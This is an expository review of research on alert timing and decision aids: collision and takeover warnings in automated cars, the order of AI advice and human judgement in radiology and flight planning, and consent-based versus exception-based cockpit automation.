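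The researchers measured how much gas was flared from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve. If a shorter alarm list had helped operators find the valve much sooner, flaring should have fallen. The shorter list may not have helped because the display showed incorrect information about the valve, so operators had to find the discrepancy in other readings however few alarms they had. The operators also knew beforehand that a valve would fail in every scenario. An operator who didn't expect a second fault might stop looking after dealing with the first, and a shorter list could make more difference in that case.

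## How far in advance an alert should come

Even a prominent and clearly worded alert is useless if it leaves the operator no time to act. Suppose a car is driving itself while the driver watches a video. When the car issues an alert to take over, the driver has to notice it, look up, understand that a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane, choose between braking and changing lanes, and then brake or steer. These steps can overlap, but a driver can't sensibly choose a response before seeing the problem.

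Lead time is the time between an alert and the operator's deadline for acting. This deadline comes before the event because a response needs time to take effect.

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres per second, so a driver who gets a takeover request seven seconds before an obstacle has about 194 metres. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs 48 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. The true lead time is therefore the 5.3 seconds the driver has to start braking, although researchers would usually call this a seven-second request.

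The braking needed to stop in time is

deceleration = *v* / (2 × (*T* − *t*)),

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *T* is the time to the obstacle when the request comes, and *t* is how long the driver takes to start braking. For the seven-second request, this gives:

| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 139 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 111 m | 3.5 m/s² |
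| 5 seconds | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 28 m | 13.9 m/s² |

A driver who starts braking after three seconds instead of two can still brake gently, but one who starts after six seconds instead of five can no longer stop in time, because few cars can brake harder than about 10 m/s². The calculation assumes that the obstacle is stationary, the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, and the driver doesn't steer around the obstacle.

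### Why an earlier alert is less certain

A forward collision warning alerts a driver who is closing on the vehicle ahead. To time it, the designer has to assume how quickly the driver will react and how hard the driver will brake. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, tested an algorithm by Burgett and colleagues that makes these assumptions explicit. If the vehicle ahead has already stopped, the algorithm gives the warning at a distance of

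*v*² / (2*d*) + 1.5*v* + a small margin,

where *d* is the deceleration the designer expects from the driver. The first term is the distance the car needs to stop, and the second is the distance it covers in the 1.5 seconds before braking starts.

At 100 km/h, if the designer expects hard braking of 8 m/s², the warning comes about 90 metres, or 3.2 seconds, before a collision (leaving out the margin). If the designer expects only 4 m/s², it comes at 138 metres, or 5.0 seconds.

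The earlier warning gives the driver 1.8 more seconds, but the vehicle ahead may move off in that time, or the driver may already have seen it and be about to brake. The alert is then unnecessary, and unnecessary alerts lower the system's predictive value.

An early alert may also come before the operator can see the reason for it. A driver warned of a crash beyond the next bend sees an empty road and may mistake a correct alert for a false alarm.

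### Early and late collision warnings

Lee and colleagues tested an early and a late warning on distracted drivers who were following another car in a high-fidelity simulator. Compared with no warning, the early warning reduced collisions by 80.7% and the late one by 50.0%.

The team also estimated collision severity, assuming it was proportional to kinetic energy. The early warning reduced severity by 96.5% and the late one by 87.5%. The late warning therefore also helped some drivers who still crashed, because they hit the other car at a lower speed.

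Both benefits came from drivers taking their foot off the accelerator sooner. The warnings didn't make them apply the brake more quickly or brake harder. In another of the team's experiments, a louder warning had no systematic effect either. A late warning apparently can't make up for lost time by hurrying the driver.

The warnings also helped drivers who weren't distracted. Drivers who complied tended to brake fairly gradually, which may make the car behind less likely to hit them. However, some drivers didn't comply. Lee and colleagues suggest that if distrust was the reason, unnecessary alarms in real cars would probably make more drivers ignore the warnings. The collision figures show the benefit of an early warning in an emergency, but they don't account for this effect of unnecessary alarms in everyday driving.

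The University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes a way to time alerts so that they annoy drivers less. Researchers measured drivers' last-moment braking, then timed the alert to come after most attentive drivers would have braked but early enough to avoid a collision. This timing suits inattentive drivers, who need the alert most.

An attentive driver may judge the same alert differently. *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) reports a simulator study in which the alarm's timing varied at 40, 60 and 70 miles per hour, with the driver following 1.7 or 2.2 seconds behind another car. Drivers thought an alarm was late if they had already started to brake, and their trust then fell substantially. Trust depended more on how promptly the alarm came than on how much it improved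 their braking.

Designers could avoid some of this distrust by having the car withhold the alert once the driver presses the brake. The finding also means trust ratings are a poor way to choose an alarm's timing, because drivers may prefer a prompt alarm even if it doesn't help them brake.

*The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (Abe and Richardson, 2004) compared early, middle and late alarms in another simulator experiment. Drivers responded to an imminent collision soonest with the early alarm and trusted the late one least. Abe (2005) attributes the faster braking with early alarms to a quicker release of the accelerator, as in the American experiments. Braking was more consistent with middle alarms than with no alarm. Late alarms sometimes delayed braking, possibly because drivers who expect an alarm wait for it.

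Early alarms also make system failures more disruptive. *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2006) found that drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to false alarms and reacted late when an alarm was missing. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false alarm, and a missing alarm made no difference to them. Early timing thus seems to increase both compliance and reliance, which helps only if the system is dependable.

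Matsuoka notes that collision warnings usually come rather late, when the risk is already high, and describes an earlier signal that was still acceptable at high and medium risk. Using it at lower risk, where most early signals would turn out to be unnecessary, may need more development and long-term tests.

### How long drivers take to resume control

A collision warning is designed for someone who is already driving. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may do something else until the car sends a takeover request, which tells them to resume control. Researchers call the time the driver has to do so the time budget. They usually measure it from the request to the moment when the car would hit an obstacle or reach the limit of what the automation can handle.

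In 2013, Gold and colleagues compared time budgets of five and seven seconds at 120 km/h. Drivers took an average of 2.10 seconds to respond with the shorter budget and 2.89 seconds with the longer one, so the longer budget gave them 1.21 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Seven seconds then became a common budget in experiments, although Gold and colleagues had found that drivers' awareness of the situation was still low with it.

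*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, typically when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Some studies instead measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. That time varies little between situations, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex, so it indicates little about whether the driver has understood the problem.

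The review cites a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds overall. Individual drivers vary even more. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so an alert timed for the average driver comes too late for the slowest ones.

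Traffic explains some of the variation. In a study by Körber and colleagues, young drivers who weren't doing another task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The effect of age is less clear. Older drivers were about as fast as younger ones in that study, but in a study by Li and colleagues, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers on real roads with a mean time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's meta-analysis. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that simulator results can differ substantially from those in real cars, but the drivers' situations may have differed too. A test driver whose job is to watch an experimental car should respond sooner than someone who has to look up from a video, so the manufacturers' figures don't show that ordinary drivers need only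 about a second. By contrast, Eriksson and Stanton concluded that even seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers.

### What happens when drivers have more time

The review also lists experiments that compared several time budgets. The table shows Gold's result beside those of Dogan and colleagues (2021), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024).

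| Experiment | Budgets tested (seconds) | Mean takeover times (seconds) | Budget recommended (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | at least 7 |
| Dogan | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| Huang and Pitts | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| Shahini | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | at least 8 |
| Wu | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Drivers often took slightly longer to respond when they had more time, but they left most of the extra time for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues call the time between the driver's first input and the end of the time budget the takeover buffer. They subtract takeover times from the recommended time budgets in the studies they list and get an average of 6.00 seconds.

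This average depends heavily on which budgets researchers chose to test. In four of the five experiments in the table, the recommended budget is the longest one tested, or at least that long. These experiments show that shorter budgets were worse, but they can't show where the benefit of more time ends.

Other studies suggest that lengthening the time budget eventually stops helping. Wan and Wu tested budgets from three to 60 seconds and considered ten seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. According to the review, results improve as the budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm or go back to what they were doing.

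The best lead time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. People may want more time than they need for safety. In a study by Yin and Pan, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

One compromise is to split the request into two signals, the first to get the driver ready and the second to require action. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the interval between the two. With seven seconds, drivers had enough time to understand the situation and were highly satisfied. With nine seconds, they paid more attention to their other task.

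### Matching the time to the driver

A car could also estimate how long its driver will need to take over and time its request to match. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tried to work out how much time such a car should add to its estimate. In a simulator in Delft, 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while doing a memory task. Seven seconds before a crash site, the car beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The driver then had to change lanes to pass the crash. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

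All the drivers avoided the crash. With more traffic, they braked harder, turned the wheel further and were more likely to feel that they had too little time. The memory task made them less satisfied with their performance and brought them closer to a collision, but it didn't measurably change how hard they braked or steered.

Performance was best with buffers of five to six seconds. The budget was always seven seconds, so a driver had a six-second buffer only after responding within one second. Because buffers depended on how quickly drivers responded and weren't assigned, drivers with long ones may have done better because they were more alert or skilled. The result doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well if the car gave them six more seconds.

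After each takeover, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. A simple line described their answers well:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

A driver who took two seconds to respond would have liked about 7.9 seconds of warning, and one who took five would have liked about 10.4. Liang and colleagues propose a rule based on these preferences for how early the alert should come. The car predicts the driver's takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

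Just past the boundary, the rule gives drivers less time even though they should need slightly more. A driver who should need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one who should need 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smoother formula would avoid this.

The rule's budgets matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. Since drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, a longer fixed budget might have achieved part of this improvement. No driver in the study experienced an adaptive budget, and a real car would have to predict the driver's takeover time before sending the request.

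*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) compared three fixed time budgets and found less benefit from additional time. In a simulator, 37 mostly young drivers were given four, eight or twelve seconds' notice to take over. Before each request, they searched for shapes on a screen or watched for red dots. No obstacle lay ahead, but the request included a countdown, and the car stopped driving itself when the time ran out.

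Drivers given 4, 8 and 12 seconds' notice took about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds to take over, with an average of 1.27, 4.61 and 8.27 seconds left. Tripling the notice added only about a second to their takeover time. The amount of notice had no significant effect on where they looked, how they steered or how well they kept their speed, though they felt more hurried with 4 seconds than with 12.

Four seconds was enough for an easy handover in this experiment, but drivers might need much longer if they have to avoid a crash. Gomaa and colleagues recommend twelve seconds in complex surroundings. Their measurements don't directly support this, because the effect of the time budget didn't differ detectably between city and countryside.

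In a second experiment, 29 drivers got a visual request seven seconds before a collision, either on the windscreen or on a tablet beside the steering wheel. They missed three requests on the windscreen and 15 on the tablet. When they did respond, their average times were similar, at 2.59 seconds for the windscreen and 2.78 seconds for the tablet. These averages leave out the missed requests, which are the most dangerous cases. More warning time wouldn't necessarily help a driver who never notices the request.

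### Why a fast takeover can still be unsafe

Takeover time measures when the driver first acts, and the action may be the wrong one. Drivers with little time tend to respond sooner but take over less well, because they overreact. A driver may brake hard at once without checking whether another car is close behind, while one who takes a second longer may see that the next lane is free. Researchers therefore also measure how the car moves after the takeover.

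One common measure is time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. If the gap is 30 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. This measure can keep falling for a while after the driver starts to brake, even if the braking is hard enough to avoid a collision. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s² and the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, after one second the gap is 21 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second, so the time to collision has fallen to 2.6 seconds. At that rate of braking, the car avoids a collision with five metres to spare.

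Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The drivers usually received no takeover request, so the time they had depended on when they noticed a problem themselves. The researchers excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 takeovers that happened while drivers were keeping their lane or following another car.

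In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake often switches the system off. A study that measures response time from the moment the system switches off would therefore miss the start of many responses. It isn't always clear from the recordings who or what began a takeover, since the system sometimes switches off on its own.

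In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. In an estimated three-quarters of the closing cases, the car stopped closing or regained its earlier time to collision within five seconds.

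These figures show that the danger often continues after the driver has responded, so a time budget has to cover more than the takeover time. Wang and Zhou can't tell whether taking over made the situation more dangerous, because drivers tend to intervene when danger is already increasing, and they can't know what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

The recordings also show a limit on how early an alert can come. In 323 of 749 safety-critical cases, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the system's recorded data left out a vehicle visible on the video, included it late or didn't match it. An alert based on those data could have come late or not at all, whatever lead time the designer had intended.

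### The ten-second minimum for automated lane keeping

Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, a car must eventually slow down and stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

If the car knows about an event in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 100 km/h, the car covers 278 metres in ten seconds and needs another 96 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The request therefore has to come at least 374 metres before the event, or about 13.5 seconds at that speed. If an obstacle appears without warning, there may be much less time, and the car may have to brake before the driver can respond.

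An alert ten seconds in advance leaves a driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds a buffer of about 7.3 seconds, more than the five to six seconds associated with the best performance in Delft. Under the rule the Delft researchers proposed, ten seconds is enough for any driver who responds within 4.7 seconds. Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers ten seconds, according to the researchers.

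The ten-second minimum therefore seems reasonable for most drivers, although the evidence comes mainly from simulators, and Wu's experiment found that 15 seconds worked better than 11. It is too short for the slowest drivers, since one driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took 25.7 seconds to take over. The car starts to stop by itself after ten seconds, so such a driver won't necessarily crash right away. But the driver may have to take over while the car is braking with traffic behind it, which none of these experiments tested.

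## Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

An aid can give its advice too early, before the operator has formed a judgement. If a radiologist opens a chest scan and a box already surrounds one spot, the radiologist sees the software's advice before forming an opinion. If the box appears only after a first reading, the radiologist can compare the advice with that reading. The final diagnosis may therefore depend on when the box appears.

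Early advice can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A dispatcher who would have estimated a delay of 20 minutes may settle on 45 after seeing a forecast of 60.

Early advice can also narrow the search. An operator who already has a plausible answer may examine only the evidence for it and never think of the alternatives. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions but covered less of the breast. Those readers were also more accurate, so a narrower search isn't always worse.

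Late advice carries the opposite risk. An operator who has committed to an answer may defend it and discount good advice.

### What a first answer is worth

Suppose an operator chooses between two options and is right 70% of the time, while the aid is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The table shows how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs if the operator answers first. The terms in brackets come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

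| First answer | Advice | Share of cases | Operator keeps the first answer | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% | Right | No reason to switch |
| Right | Wrong | 14% | Right (correct self-reliance) | Wrong (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 24% | Wrong (incorrect self-reliance) | Right (correct AI reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | Wrong | No reason to switch |

The operator and the aid disagree in 38% of cases. An operator who could always tell which of them was right would score 94% overall. One who always switched to the aid's answer would score 80%, the same as the aid. One who kept their own answer in three-quarters of the disagreements, regardless of which was right, would score 72.5%.

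Answering before seeing the aid's advice therefore helps the operator notice cases that need another look. In this example, the operator's answer contradicts 14 of every 20 wrong recommendations. If seeing the advice first led the operator to adopt it without forming their own answer in half of all cases, they would contradict only seven of the 20. The benefit is smaller if the operator and the aid tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

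For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × advice.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecast. The weight they gave the advice is 0 if they ignored it and 1 if they adopted it completely. The fitted weight was 0.65 for advice from an "enterprise AI" and 0.55 for advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. Averaging how far each participant moved gave lower figures, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert, because fitting gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the forecast.

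If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for each is 0.5. These figures therefore don't show that people who commit to a forecast always discount advice heavily. The method also can't measure the effect of advice that comes first, because there is no earlier estimate to compare with the final one. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare groups who receive the same information in different orders.

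### The flight-planning experiment

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) varied the timing of a computer's proposed plans. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each decided how to reroute four simulated flights around storms. They all had the same weather maps, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route they drew.

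Ten pilots had to draw every route themselves. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The computer showed the remaining ten a route as soon as it detected a problem, but they could still request others or draw their own.

On the first flight, 18 of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes accepted one that passed just north of a storm. Of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, only two chose that one, and six stayed further north. Four of those ten worked out routes on both sides of the storm, but none of the other 20 did.

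The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the difference. Those who drew a route had to choose it leg by leg. At one point they zoomed in on the map, saw how close the shorter route came to the storm and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots who were given a finished route looked at it on the national map and saw no problem with it. All the chosen routes were acceptable, so the narrower search did no harm on this flight.

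The computer's suggestions helped on the second flight. Four of the ten pilots without them went south of the storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group hadn't checked the winds. With computer-generated routes, 19 of 20 pilots went north.

On the third flight, the computer's default suggestion was a poor route between two severe storms, because the software treated the forecast as certain.

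| When the computer proposed a route | Pilots who worked out routes in different directions | Pilots who accepted the poor route |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatically | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Several of the pilots who received the suggestion automatically still worked out a western route, but they rejected it because of turbulence near the end and went back to the computer's plan without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One later said he would have preferred the western route. These pilots seem to have treated the early advice as the default when an alternative turned out to have a fault.

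Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the difference was four pilots against one, which could easily be due to chance. The groups given automatic and requested suggestions differed by a single pilot, and they also behaved alike on the first flight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how receiving a finished plan affects pilots than about how its timing does.

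Some pilots who drew routes by hand also chose badly. One chose the poor route without any suggestion, and another chose a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots must compare them. They warn that pilots might then fixate on those routes and overlook a better one.

### Summaries shown before or after reviews

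In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues reported an experiment that varied only the order of the information. They had preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis. The 278 participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend.

For each product, participants saw the description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and finally whichever of the two they hadn't seen. At each of these three stages, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to make positive and negative versions, so that the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

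An AI summary that came before the reviews moved participants' attitude to the product about 0.89 points towards the summary, while one that came afterwards moved it about 0.39 points. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants moved more towards the reviews.

Some of the drop in the summary's influence may be reasonable, since a summary adds little for someone who has just read reviews. The researchers also measured the change in ratings immediately after each source, which doesn't directly show how much of the first source's effect remained in the final rating. Still, the result suggests that people are less susceptible to a summary when they see the underlying evidence first, and that reading the evidence after a summary can still correct the impression it gave.

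Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27% to 28%. This comparison was not part of the planned analysis, and a source can be influential without being helpful. Still, the gap suggests that asking people what they relied on can understate the influence of AI.

Shoppers' opinions are weak evidence about trained operators. The participants had no real purchase at stake, and there was no correct rating, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries made decisions worse. A radiologist or pilot is trained to examine the evidence and may be harder to sway.

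### AI marks on medical images

Medical software can show its marks from the start (concurrent reading), after the radiologist has read the image once (second reading), or only when the radiologist asks for them. Concurrent reading can save time by directing attention to suspicious areas. Second reading lets the radiologist search the image independently first, but it requires another look at the image.

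Matsumoto and colleagues had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes shown from the start and, at least two weeks later, read them again without the boxes. The boxes marked 80% of the real lesions and wrongly marked 20% of the healthy images.

On images with a correctly marked lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the box but took 4.9 seconds longer overall. They also looked at more of the lungs, unlike the mammography readers, who searched less of the breast. The readings with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have been faster without boxes partly because they already knew the images and the task.

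All three radiologists identified more of the correctly marked lesions with the boxes than without them. But they each read fewer of the 12 healthy images correctly when those images had a false box. One radiologist read 11 correctly with the boxes and 12 without, another read two with and seven without, and the third read ten with and 12 without. These figures are imprecise because there were so few images and readers, but they show that individuals can respond very differently to the same marks.

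Other recent studies comparing reading with and without AI found different effects on reading time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). With AI, their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds, and the share of aneurysms they found rose from 88% to 97%. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, two readers took longer with AI. The junior reader's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds, and the senior reader's from 89 to 103.

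*Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* suggests that the benefit of AI depends on the task. Six radiologists looked for abnormalities on liver scans. When they had to report every abnormality, AI reduced their median time from 38 to 30 seconds. When they had to report only possible cancers that had spread from the bowel, AI saved just one second but raised the share of cancers they found from 62.5% to 66.8%, without measurably increasing false alarms. These comparisons can't show whether the AI's marks would have worked better after a first reading.

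In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven studies of lung scans published between 2010 and 2022. Readers found more nodules with the software's marks, whether the marks appeared from the start or after a first reading. In the pooled results, showing the marks after a first reading added about 78 seconds per scan, while showing them from the start saved about 11. Neither change in reading time was statistically reliable, and the 11-second figure came from only two studies. The results are useful mainly as history, since some of the software predates current AI.

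If the marks appear only on request, the radiologist can finish an independent search and then consult the software about a doubtful spot. But if the software assesses only the spots the radiologist selects, it can't reveal one they have overlooked. If it shows all its marks on request, a radiologist who feels confident may never ask for them. None of these reader studies tested marks on request. In the flight-planning experiment, which offers only indirect evidence, pilots who had to ask for a route accepted the poor one almost as often as those who received it automatically.

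Advice can also reach operators earlier than the designer intended. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their list of cases which examinations the AI had classified as normal. Some read those in the AI-supported viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the two programs didn't share annotations well. The AI's classification had influenced which viewer they used before they opened the images. This also made the groups with and without AI harder to compare, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

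### Requiring a judgement before the advice

Researchers who study advice have long asked people to answer before they see it, and second reading had already brought the same order into radiology. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people decide first or wait for advice could reduce overreliance on AI. They called such measures cognitive forcing functions. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

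People can give up a correct judgement even when they have to answer before seeing advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people predict things such as a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. They relied too much on the advice when the models largely agreed. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to conform.

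Other people keep their first answer when they should change it. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but they got only about half the puzzles right after seeing its answers, so they probably rejected a lot of good advice.

Confidence seems to make people less likely to adopt advice that conflicts with their own answer. The odds of adopting it fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, so someone who would switch half the time at one level would switch about 37% of the time at the next level up. This exploratory analysis covered only 27 people, and confident participants may have had better reasons to keep their answers.

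The two experiments show that over-reliance and stubbornness both persist when people must give their own answer before seeing the advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether this requirement made either one more or less common.

A first judgement is also more useful when the operator is skilled enough to challenge the aid. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step in 84.0% of breast-imaging assessments when the AI's risk estimate was correct, but in 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among early-stage residents. Even after answering first, a beginner may have little basis for rejecting a wrong recommendation.

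Advice that follows a first reading can also reassure people without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents classified mammograms by how suspicious the images looked, then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed a classification because the AI output showed something they had missed. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trusting the AI more than their own first judgement.

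The total extra time depends on how many cases an operator handles. If a second reading adds 78 seconds per scan, as the older lung studies suggest, a radiologist who reads 50 scans needs about another 65 minutes. Under that pressure, the radiologist may enter a hasty first answer just to see the software's marks. A radiologist who does this is much less likely to catch the software's mistakes.

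## Asking for consent, acting unless stopped, or waiting for the operator

Some automated aids can carry out what they recommend, unlike software that only draws a box on a scan, which a radiologist can ignore. Suppose an air traffic controller sends an airliner a lower altitude by data link, which delivers instructions to the cockpit as text. The flight computer could display the altitude and wait for the pilot to approve it, start the descent unless the pilot stops it, or do nothing until the pilot chooses to hand over the descent.

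Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator stops it. In a third arrangement, it takes no part in the task until the operator requests help.

| Arrangement | Who starts the exchange | What the operator must notice | What the operator must do | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | The automation, with a proposal | A fault in the proposal | Approve or refuse | The automation doesn't act |
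| Management by exception | The automation, with an action | An action that is wrong or going wrong | Stop or correct it | The action goes ahead |
| Help on request | The operator | Their own need for help | Ask, or hand over the task | The operator keeps the task |

The last column matters most when the operator is distracted. If a pilot never answers a proposal to descend, the aircraft stays at the old altitude, which is harmless in empty airspace but dangerous if another aircraft is approaching. Under management by exception, the aircraft would descend, even if the new altitude was a mistake. Designers can also combine a request with a fallback, as in automated cars that stop on their own when the driver ignores a takeover request.

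*To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, reproduces a ten-level scale by Sheridan that includes two versions of management by exception. In one, the operator has a limited time to veto an action before it happens. In the other, the automation acts at once and informs the operator afterwards. A veto period can prevent harm that would be hard to undo, but it also delays every correct action.

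### What pilots prefer

Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent and gave control as their main reason. They favoured management by exception more when they were short of time, had a high workload or were doing a less critical task.

The shift for less critical tasks makes sense because a wrong action does less harm. The case for it is less clear under time pressure. A busy pilot may not have time to give approval, but checking what the automation has just done also takes time. If the pilot skips that check to save time, nobody is catching the automation's errors.

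In the survey, 78.2% of pilots said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also said overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. These answers show what pilots wanted and remembered, but not which arrangement would have led to fewer errors.

### Why pilots approve faulty proposals

Consent protects against a bad action only if the operator notices that it is bad. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divided the problems a pilot must notice into two types. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect, or does more or less than expected.

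In Olson and Sarter's (2001) simulator study, *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

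Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent. This is reasonable if the aircraft will land from the opposite direction, because the old restrictions may no longer apply. But if the aircraft is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the pilot to meet those restrictions.

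A pilot who checks the display after this change will find the new runway and may not think to look for the missing restrictions. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the indications they expect to change. This may explain the pattern in the simulator, because when the automation does too little, the expected change is missing from the place where the pilot looks, whereas any extra change it makes may be somewhere else.

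Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. A request for approval should therefore list an action's consequences, including anything it will delete. A pilot who sees "Change to runway 27 left and delete three altitude restrictions?" can object to the deletion, which the shorter prompt "Change to runway 27 left?" leaves out.

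Making an instruction easier to carry out can also remove a chance to check it. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that loaded data-link instructions directly into the flight computer and the autopilot controls. Pilots with this system knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot. Pilots who enter an altitude themselves may have more reason to compare it with their current altitude.

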